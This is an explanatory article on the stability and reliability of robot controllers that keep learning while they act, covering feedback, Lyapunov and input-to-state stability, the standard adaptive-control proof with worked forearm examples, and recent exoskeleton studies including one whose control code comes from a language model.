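# Stability of systems that keep learning while they act, and the reliability of robots among people

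## Systems whose rules change while they run

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that adjust their own settings while running a machine. It developed in aviation in the 1950s. A fast aircraft responds to its controls very differently at different speeds and heights, and no single group of settings worked for all of them, so engineers tried to build autopilots that retuned themselves in flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, find the earliest engineering use of the idea in a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, which describes an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A robot whose neural network (a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights) keeps training while the robot works also fits that definition. It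 has the same difficulty as earlier adaptive systems, because the robot's motion supplies the data for learning, the learning changes the controller, and the controller changes the motion.

### The parts of the loop

An elbow exoskeleton is a brace with a motor at the joint that helps the wearer lift things. In this example, the plant, or the physical system being controlled, is the arm, brace and motor together. The controller is the program that reads the joint's sensors and sets the motor's torque, or turning force, up to a thousand times a second. The state, x, is the set of quantities that determine what the plant does next for given inputs. For the elbow, these are mainly its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers in the controller's formulas, such as the peak torque.

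The torque moves the arm, and the arm's new angle changes the next torque. Engineers call this circular influence feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of a textbook's web companion, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. A dynamical system is anything whose present condition determines, by some rule, how that condition changes. The system is a closed loop while the connection forms a cycle, and an open loop when the cycle is broken. Feedback lets a controller correct errors that its designer never foresaw. It can also make a stable machine unstable. If the motor's push arrives late, when the arm is already swinging back, the push adds to the swing.

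State and parameters can be hard to tell apart, because controllers can store values and update them as they run. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an elbow exoskeleton whose control code comes from a large language model. The program that a GPT model wrote for dumbbell curls tracks whether the arm is rising or falling. While the arm is falling, the program limits the assistance, and at every control cycle it either keeps that limit or lowers it. The limit is part of the state, because a fixed formula updates it. The program's peak torque of 1.55 newton metres is a parameter, since it stays the same for the whole trial and changes only if the language model rewrites the code afterwards.

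### Two equations, one system

If nobody and nothing touches the parameters, the closed loop obeys

dx/dt = f(x, θ)  and  dθ/dt = 0.

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes. If the parameters respond to what happens, the pair becomes

dx/dt = f(x, θ)  and  dθ/dt = g(x, θ),

where g is the learning rule. Serhiy Yanchuk sets out these two pairs in a contribution to Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*, with different letters and more general names. Yanchuk calls the quantities that trigger the adaptation the "function" of the system and the part that does the adapting its "structure". In a network of oscillating units, the function is the motion of the units and the structure is the strength of the connections between them. The structure can be far the larger of the two. A hundred units can have ten thousand connections, so letting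 the connections adapt turns a problem with a hundred moving quantities into one with more than ten thousand. A robot joint with a neural network for a controller is lopsided in the same way, with a handful of states and thousands of weights.

Once θ changes, the word "parameter" is slightly misleading, because mathematically θ is then part of the state. The machine is more accurately described as one larger system whose state is x and θ together. That larger system is nonlinear even when the plant is linear. In a linear system, doubling the starting disturbance doubles everything that follows, and much engineering practice relies on this property.

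Suppose a motor is used to balance a forearm near upright with a weight in the hand. Let x be the forearm's lean and u the motor's contribution. With heavy damping and suitable units, dx/dt = x + u, where the x term reflects gravity making any lean grow. The controller pushes back in proportion to the lean, so u = −θx. If θ is held fixed, the loop follows the linear equation dx/dt = (1 − θ)x, and the arm returns to upright when θ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

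Adding the learning rule dθ/dt = x² makes the response stiffen for as long as the arm leans. The term θx is now a product of two changing quantities. Because x² + (θ − 1)² stays constant, the pair (x, θ) moves along a circle. From a lean of 1 and θ = 0, the lean first grows to 1.41, because the response is still too weak, and then shrinks towards zero while θ climbs to 2.41. Doubling the starting lean to 2 raises the peak to only 2.24, well short of twice the earlier peak, and θ ends at 3.24. The controller's final stiffness therefore depends on how far the arm leaned at the start.

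Annaswamy and Fradkov write the typical adaptive controller in this form, with one equation for the control signal and another for the changing parameter, and observe that the two together make the closed loop nonlinear. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes an inner loop, consisting of the process and an ordinary regulator, and an outer loop that estimates and adjusts the regulator's parameters. Designers like to analyse the loops separately, assuming that the outer one is slow, but Åström warns that turning down the learning rate does not easily guarantee that the parameters change slowly. The alternative, known as dual control, is to compute the best control for the states and uncertain parameters together. Åström notes that its equations can be solved numerically only in very simple cases.

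### Frozen, retrained and live

It matters a great deal when the parameters θ change. Control engineers have long distinguished between kinds of change. The lecture *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) separates tuning on demand from continuous adaptation, and both from gain scheduling, in which a controller changes its parameters according to a direct measurement of its surroundings. A schedule worked out beforehand involves no learning during operation, however often the settings change. For robots that learn, the useful division is between frozen learning, retraining between periods of use, and live learning. Exoskeletons from the last two years include examples of all three.

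In frozen learning, the controller learns first, and its parameters then stay fixed while it works. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) describes a hip exoskeleton controller that learned in simulation, using a model of human muscles and bones. People then walked with it on a treadmill, on the level and on five-degree slopes. This seems to be the usual approach for large networks. In *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed leg exoskeletons through October 2026 and found that networks were trained on data from many people or in simulation, while tuning on the wearer was largely limited to a few parameters. The representative studies they tabulate adjusted between two and six parameters, such as the size and timing of the torque. Tuning on the wearer is limited because people tire, measuring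 how much energy a walker burns takes a long time, and nobody can reset a person to the same condition to compare two settings fairly.

A frozen controller runs the same program that engineers tested, but the person wearing the device still adjusts to it. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) describes the controller and wearer as each changing the conditions under which the other operates.

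Ma and colleagues' elbow exoskeleton is the clearest case of retraining between uses. After each trial, a language model receives measurements of muscle activity, a record of whether the wearer completed the task, and the wearer's comments. It then keeps the current code, returns to an older version or writes a new one. During a trial the code does not change, and a separate program caps the torque at 9 newton metres and its rate of change at 55 newton metres per second. Between trials, a person or a program can check the next version before it is used.

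During that pause, Ma and colleagues' software ran each new program on prepared sequences of joint positions, checking its inputs, outputs, numbers and speed. The prepared positions could not respond to the torque, so this was an open-loop test of a program meant for a closed loop. Starting programs from three of the language models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) went on to human trials, where they obstructed the lowering of the arm so badly that the wearer could not finish three dumbbell curls. After one round of revision he completed every task, but he remained highly dissatisfied with those three models' help in the curls. Unexpected events were even harder to handle. When he dropped a water bag of about 17.5 kilograms early in the lift, the GPT program kept assisting, and average activity in his left triceps rose to 7.24 per cent of its maximum, from 4.80 per cent in a normal trial. All these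 results come from one healthy 20-year-old, so the percentages are weak evidence about other people, but the gap between checking code and checking a closed loop does not depend on the sample size.

Some tuning falls between retraining a system and letting it learn live. In *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (2025), an evolutionary search, which tries out settings and shifts towards the better ones, continuously adjusted the stiffness of a leg exoskeleton on six healthy people over two days. The search appeared to settle on a distinct set of stiffnesses for each person. In the validation trials, however, those settings made no measurable difference to how people performed, so stable parameters evidently don't prove that a system has learned anything useful.

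Some systems learn without pausing, and they don't all need a neural network to do it. The soft exoskeleton in *A Shank Angle-Based Control System* (2025) describes its assistance with two bell-shaped curves and updates their parameters at every stride, using only motion sensors. In *OLIVE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a hip exoskeleton, weighing about 2.4 kilograms, that runs a frozen base network and adds a correction that it relearns as the person walks. In one configuration they analyse, the base has 16,384 weights and the correction has at most 4,096 adjustable numbers. The learning rule rewards falling muscle activity, low estimated effort and a balanced, symmetrical gait, and penalises sudden changes of torque.

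Six healthy people tried OLIVE on flat ground, stairs, slopes and cobblestones. It scored 0.67 for effort reduction on a scale from 0 to 1, while a network that started from the same base but stayed frozen scored 0.45. OLIVE's learning levelled off after about 1,800 steps. These results are preliminary, but they support letting the system keep learning during use.

The argument for its stability is much weaker. Liu, Yu and colleagues reason that the base never changes, so the size of the correction cannot exceed the product of the sizes of the two small matrices that make it up. They add that a gate on the correction and the step size keep it bounded, and call the result a "Lyapunov-like stability guarantee". The inequality is correct, but both matrices are themselves being learned, and the stated rule does not cap their sizes in general. Even capped weights would not guarantee stability.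 In the forearm example, θ = 0.5 is bounded, yet the arm falls over. OLIVE also improves a "motion stability" score from 0.76 to 0.91, but that score measures how little the body's centre of mass wanders, which is a useful but different property.

### A learning rule is a dynamical system too

OLIVE updates its weights by gradient descent, the method behind most neural networks. Let L(θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the controller does with parameters θ. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and the rule takes a step the other way:

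θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. Repeated, this is a dynamical system with θ as its state, and it can misbehave with no robot attached. Suppose there is one parameter and the loss is a simple bowl, L = ½hθ², where h is the curvature. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. With h = 10, a step size of 0.05 halves the distance to the bottom every time. At 0.19 the rule overshoots, lands at nine tenths of the distance on the far side, and still converges. At 0.21 it lands 1.1 times as far away and runs off. The border lies where the curvature equals 2/η.

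Real networks have many curvatures, which change during training. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), gradient descent stays close to the smooth path that infinitely small steps would trace as long as training is stable, and it leaves that path once the largest curvature reaches 2/η. The largest curvature can then hover at this threshold while the parameters jump back and forth across the steepest directions. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes this regime, which is usually called the edge of stability. The oscillation need not ruin training, and in the small models that *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses exactly, it pushes the parameters towards flatter regions.

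All of that applies to a fixed loss, such as one computed from training data in a file. On a robot that learns live, the data are the robot's own motion, so the loss changes with x, which changes with θ. In OLIVE, a weight affects its reward through the wearer's muscles, for which nobody has an exact equation. Engineers encountered a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s. The MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues proposed in 1958 for making a machine follow a reference signal, moves a parameter down the gradient of the squared tracking error. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the rule could produce instability, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement of the error.

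Flight engineers of that period mostly learned such things by flying. In a lecture, Åström calls it "the brave era", when people had an idea, then built, simulated and flew a system without analysis. He recalls the crash in November 1967 of an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive autopilot, whose logic did not raise the gain fast enough. A robot strapped to a person's hip leaves less room for testing this way. This raises the questions of what must be true of the plant, the learning rule and the person for the joint system to behave well, and who can check it.

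## What it means for a system to be stable

Control engineers use "stable" for several properties, and a machine can have one without the others. Most of the definitions refer to an equilibrium, a state that the system never leaves if it starts there. Below, the equilibrium is x = 0 and |x| is the distance from it. For now, the parameters θ stay fixed, so the closed loop obeys dx/dt = f(x).

### Staying near and coming back

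Lyapunov stability takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It means that a small enough disturbance has only a small effect, however long one waits:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

Here ε is the allowed deviation, and δ is how close to equilibrium the system must start to stay within ε. A frictionless pendulum that hangs straight down is stable in this sense. A light tap sets it swinging in a small arc that never grows, though it never comes to rest.

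Asymptotic stability adds the return to equilibrium:

Lyapunov stability, and x(t) → 0 whenever |x(0)| < δ₀, for some δ₀ > 0.

A pendulum with friction meets the definition. The definition requires a system to stay near its equilibrium as well as return to it, because some systems return without staying near. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of a point that travels round a circle in one direction at a speed of sin²(φ/2), where φ is its angle from the resting point. If the point starts just short of the resting point, it approaches it slowly. If it starts 0.1 radians past, it has to go almost all the way round, and it takes 40 units of time just to reach the far side. A robot joint that moved like this would pass any test of whether it eventually came back, even though it could swing through nearly a full turn on the way.

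The return can also be very slow. Exponential stability rules this out by requiring |x(t)| ≤ Ce^(−λt)|x(0)| for some positive C and λ. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, describe a system that converges without meeting this condition. At each step, it replaces x with x/√(x² + 1). Starting from x = 1, it takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 to reach 0.01.

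Boundedness is a much weaker property:

|x(t)| ≤ B for all t ≥ 0, where B is some finite number that may depend on the start.

A pendulum with friction, on a rigid rod, can be balanced upright, but the slightest touch makes it fall and swing until it comes to rest at the bottom. Its angle and speed stay bounded throughout. The upright position is still not Lyapunov stable, because that would require the pendulum to stay near the top after any small enough touch.

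Asymptotic stability covers only starts that are close enough to equilibrium. The region of attraction is the full set of starts from which the system returns:

R = {x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞}.

In the earlier forearm example, gravity makes a lean x grow and the motor pushes back with θx. If θ is fixed at 2 and the motor can supply at most 1.2 units, the arm recovers from any lean below 1.2 and falls from any lean above it. The upright position is therefore asymptotically stable, but not globally. Raising θ to 200 would not widen the range of leans from which the arm recovers, because that range depends on the motor's strength.

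### When something keeps pushing

A robot at work is rarely left alone. People lean on it, its sensors err and its targets move. Let w stand for all such outside inputs. Input-to-state stability means that the effect of the start fades and that the remaining deviation depends on the largest input so far:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |w|),

where β shrinks to zero with time and γ rises from zero as the input grows. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, shows with the equation dx/dt = −arctan x + w that asymptotic stability does not guarantee this. Without an input, x returns to zero from any start. But the restoring pull never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, so a steady push of 2 drives x away for ever. A cart that a weak motor pulls back to its place would behave in the same way.

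Sontag also analyses a robot arm that turns about a pivot while its hand slides in and out. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed target, but some bounded movements of the target set up a resonance in which the arm's motion grows without limit. A learning rule that keeps shifting the target could produce such movements, so tests with fixed targets are poor evidence of stability in a robot that learns where to go.

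Finite gain is the stricter requirement that the response be at most a fixed multiple of the input:

‖x‖ ≤ γ‖w‖, with one number γ for every input.

The double bars measure a signal over a whole run, for instance as the square root of the sum of its squares. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses this definition for neural controllers and counts the starting state as part of w. The temperature of a motor winding is input-to-state stable but has no finite gain, because heating grows with the square of the current. In suitable units, a steady current of 1 warms the winding by 1, a current of 10 by 100, and a current of 100 by 10,000, so no single multiple of the current bounds the warming for all currents.

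These input properties matter for learning because they help determine whether two connected systems are stable. Sontag shows that a chain of input-to-state stable systems, each driving the next, is itself input-to-state stable. A robot and a learner that keeps learning while the robot acts drive each other in a loop, so the result requires an extra condition on the gains. Take dx/dt = −x + 2z and dz/dt = −z + 2x. Each equation is input-to-state stable when the other variable is treated as an outside input, but the combined system is unstable because each equation doubles the disturbance it receives. The combined system is stable if 0.5 replaces 2 in both equations.

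### Comparing one run with another

Incremental stability drops the equilibrium and compares trajectories with each other. In its exponential form,

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ Ce^(−λt)|x₁(0) − x₂(0)| for every pair of trajectories.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) calls a system with this behaviour contracting. If one of the two trajectories stays at an equilibrium, the condition becomes ordinary exponential stability, as Forni and Sepulchre (2012) point out in *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis*. Without an equilibrium, the trajectories of a contracting system can grow without bound. In an example from Tran and colleagues, the gap between two trajectories halves at every step while both travel off without end, like two identical carts chasing a target that moves away at constant speed.

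The converse fails too. In another of Tran and colleagues' examples, here with its moving reference point placed at zero, each step halves the state's distance to zero and rotates the state about zero by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance before the step. Every run converges exponentially, and the gain is finite. But if two runs start in the same direction from zero, at distances 100 and 103.14, then after one step they are on opposite sides of zero, and the gap between them has grown from 3.14 to 101.57. The gap eventually shrinks toward zero, but no bound that depends only on its initial size can cover how large it becomes first.

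Contraction appeals to people who work with neural networks because it converts a bound on error into a bound on distance. In the simplest case, if the system contracts at rate α and a disturbance never exceeds d, the disturbed run ends up within d/α of the undisturbed one. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat a network's learning error as the disturbance. Using this result still requires establishing a d that holds in every state the robot may reach.

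### Lyapunov's direct method

Checking any of these definitions by solving the equations is usually hopeless. Lyapunov's direct method replaces the solution with a single energy-like quantity V. The damped pendulum, which both Dahleh and colleagues and Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, work through, shows each step. Let φ be its angle from straight down and ω its angular speed. With mass m, length l, gravity g and friction b,

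dφ/dt = ω  and  ml² dω/dt = −mgl sin φ − bω.

The method begins with a guess for V, which must be zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby. The energy of motion plus the energy of height will do:

V = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos φ).

The next step is to find how fast V changes as the pendulum moves. The chain rule gives

dV/dt = ml²ω(dω/dt) + mgl ω sin φ = −bω².

The gravity terms cancel, leaving −bω² as the energy's rate of change. This is never positive, so the energy never rises, which proves Lyapunov stability without solving for φ(t). For any tolerance around the resting state, there is a lowest energy on its border. A pendulum that starts close enough to rest has less energy than that, and since it never gains energy, it can't cross the border.

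Proving asymptotic stability takes one more step, because dV/dt is zero whenever ω is zero, which happens at the top of every swing. Gravity then pulls the pendulum back at once, so it starts losing energy again. The energy can stay constant only if the pendulum remains at rest, either hanging straight down or balanced straight up. LaSalle's theorem generalizes this reasoning. If a trajectory is bounded and V never rises along it, the trajectory approaches the largest set of states in which the system can remain with dV/dt = 0.

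The same V gives part of the region of attraction. A pendulum balanced upright has an energy of 2mgl, so one that starts with less than that, and within half a turn of the bottom, cannot go over the top and must settle. If the rod is half a metre long, a hanging pendulum will settle after any knock that sets it turning at less than about 8.9 radians per second. The true region is larger because friction removes energy on the way up.

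These results depend on finding a suitable V, and the method includes no procedure for finding one, according to course notes from Caltech. A failed guess proves nothing about the system. With the constants set to 1, Dahleh and colleagues add to the energy to get V = ½ω² + ½(φ + ω)² + 2(1 − cos φ), whose rate of change is −(ω² + φ sin φ). This rate is negative everywhere near the bottom except at rest, so V proves asymptotic stability without LaSalle's theorem.

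The same V can sometimes prove stability for many parameter values. Tedrake gives the example dx/dt = −x + αx³, with V = ½x². When α is 1, V falls for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. If α is known only to lie between ¾ and 1½, V is certain to fall only for nonzero x within about 0.82 of zero. Because α does not appear in V, this result holds even if α changes within that range during the motion.

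### What changes when the parameters move

Usually a suitable V does depend on the parameters, and then changing them can add energy. For example, a controller might be able to set the stiffness of a lightly damped spring carrying a unit mass to 1 or 4. With either setting held fixed, the mass comes to rest. But if the controller switches to 4 whenever the mass is furthest out and to 1 whenever it passes the centre, the swings grow. Ignoring the slight friction, a mass released at distance 1 passes the centre at speed 2 and reaches distance 2 on the other side, and each later half-swing doubles the distance again. To address this difficulty, Saccani and colleagues let a new neural controller take over only when the state is small enough for that controller's gain. The standard proof for adaptive controllers accounts for changing parameters by including their errors in V.

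The parameters need not converge even when the physical motion does. In the forearm example, with live learning and no limit on the motor, the first lean of 1 left θ at 2.41. If somebody keeps knocking the arm to a lean of 1 after it has settled, each recovery follows a wider circle in the (x, θ) plane than the last. θ climbs to 2.73, then 3, reaching 1 + √(n + 1) after n leans, which is 11 after 99 leans and 101 after 9,999. The arm returns upright every time, so anyone watching only the lean would see nothing wrong. Between knocks, the pair (x, θ) is Lyapunov stable once θ exceeds 1, but it is never asymptotically stable, because nothing brings θ back.

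Theorems about adaptive controllers often conclude that all signals stay bounded and that the error tends to zero. Brian Anderson, a control theorist, remarked in 2005 that such theorems would permit a million amperes in a ten-watt motor. The forearm's signals, for example, are bounded from every start, and its lean always shrinks to zero. But if θ starts at −100, the motor pushes hard the wrong way. A lean of 1 then grows to 101 before it shrinks, and the motor's command exceeds 5,000 along the way.

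Such growth is temporary instability. For a while, the parameters have values at which the frozen loop would be unstable, and the state grows until learning corrects them. The earlier run, from a lean of 1 and θ = 0, was a mild case, but with the motor limit of 1.2 units restored, the arm does not recover. The lean passes 1.2 while θ is still about 0.25, and beyond that point even full torque cannot hold the arm, so it falls while θ keeps rising. The convergence proof assumed a motor of unlimited strength. With the limit, a brief excursion takes the arm permanently out of its region of attraction. Even if the motor were strong enough, a short excursion could injure a person in the way.

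### Stable, safe and reliable

Safety depends on which states the machine reaches. Suppose a robot gripper moves to its target without overshoot from any starting point, and someone's hand is resting on the target. The motion may satisfy every definition above and still crush the hand. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and the hand stops the gripper 3 centimetres short, the gripper presses with 60 newtons for as long as the hand is there. The equations in the proof describe a gripper in free air, but contact makes the hand part of the system being controlled. Engineers then often turn to passivity, a limit on the energy that the robot can give out.

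The opposite case is a robot that never settles but does no harm. Suppose its position x obeys dx/dt = −x + x³ + a, another of Tedrake's examples, and the disturbance a keeps varying between −¼ and ¼. The robot then has no fixed resting point. But at a distance of 0.82 from the centre, V = ½x² decreases for every value of a in that range, so a robot that starts within that distance stays within it. The robot does no harm if there is nothing in that region that it could hurt.

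Engineers can prove this kind of safety directly with a barrier function B that is positive in every failure state and never increases along any trajectory. A system that starts where B is negative can then never reach a failure state. The proof works even if the system doesn't converge, but somebody has to list the failures beforehand, including the hand on the target.

Reliability usually means the probability that a machine does its job without failing, under stated conditions and for a stated time. A robot that never moves is stable and probably safe, but it is not reliable because it doesn't do its job. A robot can also be proven stable and still have a position sensor that fails at random, on average once in 100 hours. Its chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without that fault is about 92 per cent, and a Lyapunov function that proves the robot is stable while the sensor works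 does not change that chance.

Learning during operation makes that chance harder to estimate. A thousand trouble-free hours are good evidence about a controller that has stopped learning, because the same program will run tomorrow in similar conditions. If the controller is still learning, its parameters may have changed since those hours were recorded. In the forearm example, the record would show 9,999 successful recoveries, but none of them at the gain the controller has now reached.

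## The standard proof that a learning controller is stable, premise by premise

The usual proof that an adaptive controller is stable puts the state and the parameter error into one Lyapunov function. The forearm example is small enough to show every step. Let a be the rate at which a lean grows when the motor is off, and suppose the designer doesn't know its value. The plant, the controller and the learning rule are

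dx/dt = ax + u,  u = −kx,  dk/dt = γx².

The gain k is the parameter called θ earlier, and the positive number γ sets how fast it grows. Setting a = 1 and γ = 1 gives the forearm near upright again.

### The proof

Substituting the controller into the plant gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so any frozen gain larger than a would bring the arm back. Let k* be one such gain. It appears only in the proof, and the designer needs to know only that some such number exists. The Lyapunov function is

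V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term alone won't do, because it grows whenever k is below a. With both terms, the chain rule gives

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x².

The first product comes from the motion and the second from the learning. The terms in the changing gain k cancel by design, so the rate of change of V is never positive. Slotine and Li (1991) explain in *Applied Nonlinear Control* that they start such a design by guessing V, then choose control and learning rules that make it fall.

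Since V never increases, x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so it converges to some limit. This does not yet prove that x goes to zero, because V can converge while still making short, steep drops. Liberzon (2013), in *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control*, describes a series of pulses of equal height, each narrower than the last. If x² behaved like that, the total area under the pulses could be finite, and V could converge even though x kept returning to the same size.

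Barbalat's lemma rules this out. The lemma is that if a function approaches a finite limit and its rate of change is uniformly continuous, then that rate goes to zero. A bounded second derivative is enough to make the rate uniformly continuous. Here the second derivative of V is 2(k* − a)(k − a)x², which is bounded because x and k are. Therefore dV/dt goes to zero, and so does x.

This kind of argument requires first proving that the signals are bounded. Liberzon mentions a famous paper by Monopoli that applied it to an adaptive system without doing so first. For many years afterwards, people tried to work out whether the paper's claim was correct anyway.

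LaSalle's theorem would also complete the proof for the forearm, but Barbalat's lemma is more common in adaptive control because it applies to equations that change with time, such as those for a robot following a moving target.

### What the final gain records

In this example γx² + (k − a)² stays constant, so the outcome can be worked out exactly. If k starts below a, then

peak lean = √(x(0)² + (k(0) − a)²/γ),

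final gain = a + √((k(0) − a)² + γx(0)²).

With a = 1, γ = 1 and k(0) = 0, a first lean of 1 gives the peak of 1.41 and final gain of 2.41 seen earlier. A first lean of 10 rises only to 10.05 but leaves the gain at 11.05, so the final gain depends on the size of the first lean.

The final gain also gives little information about a, only that a is smaller than the gain. A gain of 2.41 could equally come from a plant with a = 0 and a first lean of 2.41, or from one with a = −0.66 and a first lean of 3. The second plant would have recovered with the motor off. Someone who had also logged the first lean could calculate a, but the controller doesn't.

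Liberzon presents a nearly identical controller as a way of estimating a. If a were known, u = −(a + 1)x would be a good control, so the controller uses the same formula with an estimate in place of a. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. In the two runs above, the "estimate" k − 1 ends at 1.41 and 10.05, although a is 1. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois more accurately describe the method as searching through controller gains until one works.

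### Where each premise enters

The proof assumes that the model has the right form, that the designer knows the sign of the control's effect, that the unknowns are constant, that no disturbance acts on the plant, and that the control acts without lag. It also assumes that the motor is strong enough. When the motor was limited to 1.2 units, this assumption failed and the forearm fell.

The proof relies on the form of the model when it substitutes (a − k)x for dx/dt. If the plant is really dx/dt = ax + x³ + u, then dV/dt gains a term x⁴ and becomes positive once x² exceeds k* − a. With a = 1, γ = 1 and k(0) = 0, the lean grows without bound from every nonzero start, because the gain grows too slowly to stop it.

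A designer who knows that a cubic term exists, but not its size, can fix this by changing the controller to u = −kx − k₃x³ and adding the learning rule dk₃/dt = γx⁴. V gains a third term for the error in k₃, and the unknown terms in its derivative cancel as before. Slotine and Li treat nonlinear first-order plants in the same way. The model can therefore be nonlinear, as long as it includes every term that matters.

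The sign matters when the control acts through an unknown factor b, so that dx/dt = ax + bu. If b is positive, the proof still works once the second term of V is multiplied by b and k* is chosen larger than a/b. If b is negative, that V is no longer positive around the equilibrium, and the controller itself fails because every increase in gain pushes x harder away from zero. With a = 1, b = −1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. For many machines, knowing the sign of b is a mild requirement. Slotine and Li give the example of a car, where the designer knows that braking slows it down.

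A controller can stabilise this plant without knowing the sign of b. According to notes from the University of Illinois, Morse conjectured in 1983 that this was impossible, and Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year. Nussbaum's kind of controller works by alternating the sign of its gain, and the drawback is that the swings keep getting larger until one in the right direction is strong enough to stop the growth. *Adaptive Control of a Simple Nonlinear System without a priori Information* (Lozano, 1992) reaches a similar result by keeping the estimate of b away from zero.

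The drawback of finding a motor's direction by trial is the time spent pushing the wrong way. *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems via Switching Control* examines a related controller, by Martensson, that may search through many candidate gains before it finds one that works. The system's state stays bounded and converges to zero, but it can make large excursions from arbitrarily small initial values, so the system is not Lyapunov stable. Most people would probably not accept such excursions in an exoskeleton they were wearing.

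The proof assumes that the unknowns are constant when it treats k* as fixed in the derivative of V. In the forearm example this condition is easy to meet, because a may vary as long as it always stays at least a little below one fixed k*. But when a controller has to match a particular motion, there is usually one ideal set of gains, and it changes whenever the plant does. The derivative of V then contains an extra term that can be positive or negative.

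A disturbance d adds the product xd to dV/dt, which can make dV/dt positive. If the motor lags, it responds to an old value of x, so the cancellation fails.

### Following a reference model

Most machines have to follow commands as well as return to rest. In model reference adaptive control, the designer writes down a reference model, a formula for how the plant ought to respond to a command r, and the controller adjusts itself until the plant responds in that way. For a first-order plant with b positive, the equations are

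plant: dx/dt = ax + bu,

reference model: dx_m/dt = −a_m x_m + b_m r,

controller: u = −kx + lr.

If a and b were known, the gains k* = (a + a_m)/b and l* = b_m/b would make the plant behave exactly like the model. Here k* is one particular number, where the forearm proof could use any sufficiently large one. With e = x − x_m as the tracking error, the learning rules are

dk/dt = γex  and  dl/dt = −γer.

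Each rule multiplies the error by the signal that its gain acts on. The Lyapunov function has one term for the tracking error and one for each gain:

V = e²/2 + b[(k − k*)² + (l − l*)²]/(2γ),  with  dV/dt = −a_m e².

The rest of the proof is unchanged if a_m is positive and the command r is bounded. The Illinois notes credit Parks with introducing this Lyapunov-based design in 1966. His approach lets engineers choose the learning rule to make the loop stable, instead of finding out afterwards whether it is, as they had to with the MIT rule.

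Slotine and Li simulate the case a = 1, b = 3, a_m = b_m = 4 and γ = 2, with both gains starting at zero. The tracking error goes to zero for both a constant command of 4 and the command 4 sin 3t, but the gains converge to their ideal values of 5/3 and 4/3 only with the sine wave.

Larger plants require more prior knowledge, especially when the controller can measure only the output. For linear plants of this kind, Slotine and Li make four assumptions about properties that the learning rule cannot estimate. The designer must know the plant's order (its number of states), its relative degree (how many times one must differentiate the output before the input appears), and the sign of the control's effect. The plant must also be minimum-phase, which means that no hidden part of its motion grows while the controller holds the output on its path.

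### Slotine and Li's controller for robot arms

A robot arm is harder because its joints push on one another. Swinging the upper arm throws the forearm outwards, and the inertia at the shoulder motor depends on how far the elbow is bent. Matsuno and Cheah sketch the history in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025). Takegaki and Arimoto showed that simple feedback on position and speed, plus compensation for gravity, brings an arm to a fixed position. Slotine and Li then showed how to make an arm with unknown masses follow a moving target. *A Differential-Cascaded Approach for Adaptive Control of Robot Manipulators* (2021) describes their controller as a standard since the late 1980s.

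Let q be the list of joint angles, v = dq/dt the joint speeds and τ the motor torques. The arm obeys

H(q) dv/dt + C(q, v)v + g(q) = τ,

where H is the inertia matrix, the C term contains the forces that the joints' motion exerts on one another, and g is the pull of gravity. If q_d is the desired motion and e = q − q_d, the controller first computes a corrected target speed, v_r = dq_d/dt − Λe, which leads the arm back towards its path. The remaining speed error is s = v − v_r. The control and learning laws are

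τ = Yθ − Ks  and  dθ/dt = −ΓYᵀs.

Here θ is the list of learned parameters, and Λ, K and Γ are positive gain matrices. Y is a matrix that the controller can compute from the measured and desired motion. Its defining property is that, with the true parameters θ*, the product Yθ* equals H dv_r/dt + Cv_r + g, the torque needed to move at the corrected target speed. So Yθ is the controller's current best guess at that torque, and −Ks is ordinary damping. The Lyapunov function is

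V = ½sᵀHs + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ − θ*),  with  dV/dt = −sᵀKs.

The first term has the form of kinetic energy, with the speed error in place of the speed. Its derivative includes a term from the inertia H, which changes as the arm bends. If C is written in a suitable form, the C term cancels this one, which Slotine and Li trace to conservation of energy. The torque error Y(θ − θ*) cancels against the learning term, as k did in the forearm example. Barbalat's lemma then gives s → 0, and because de/dt = −Λe + s, the position error e also goes to zero.

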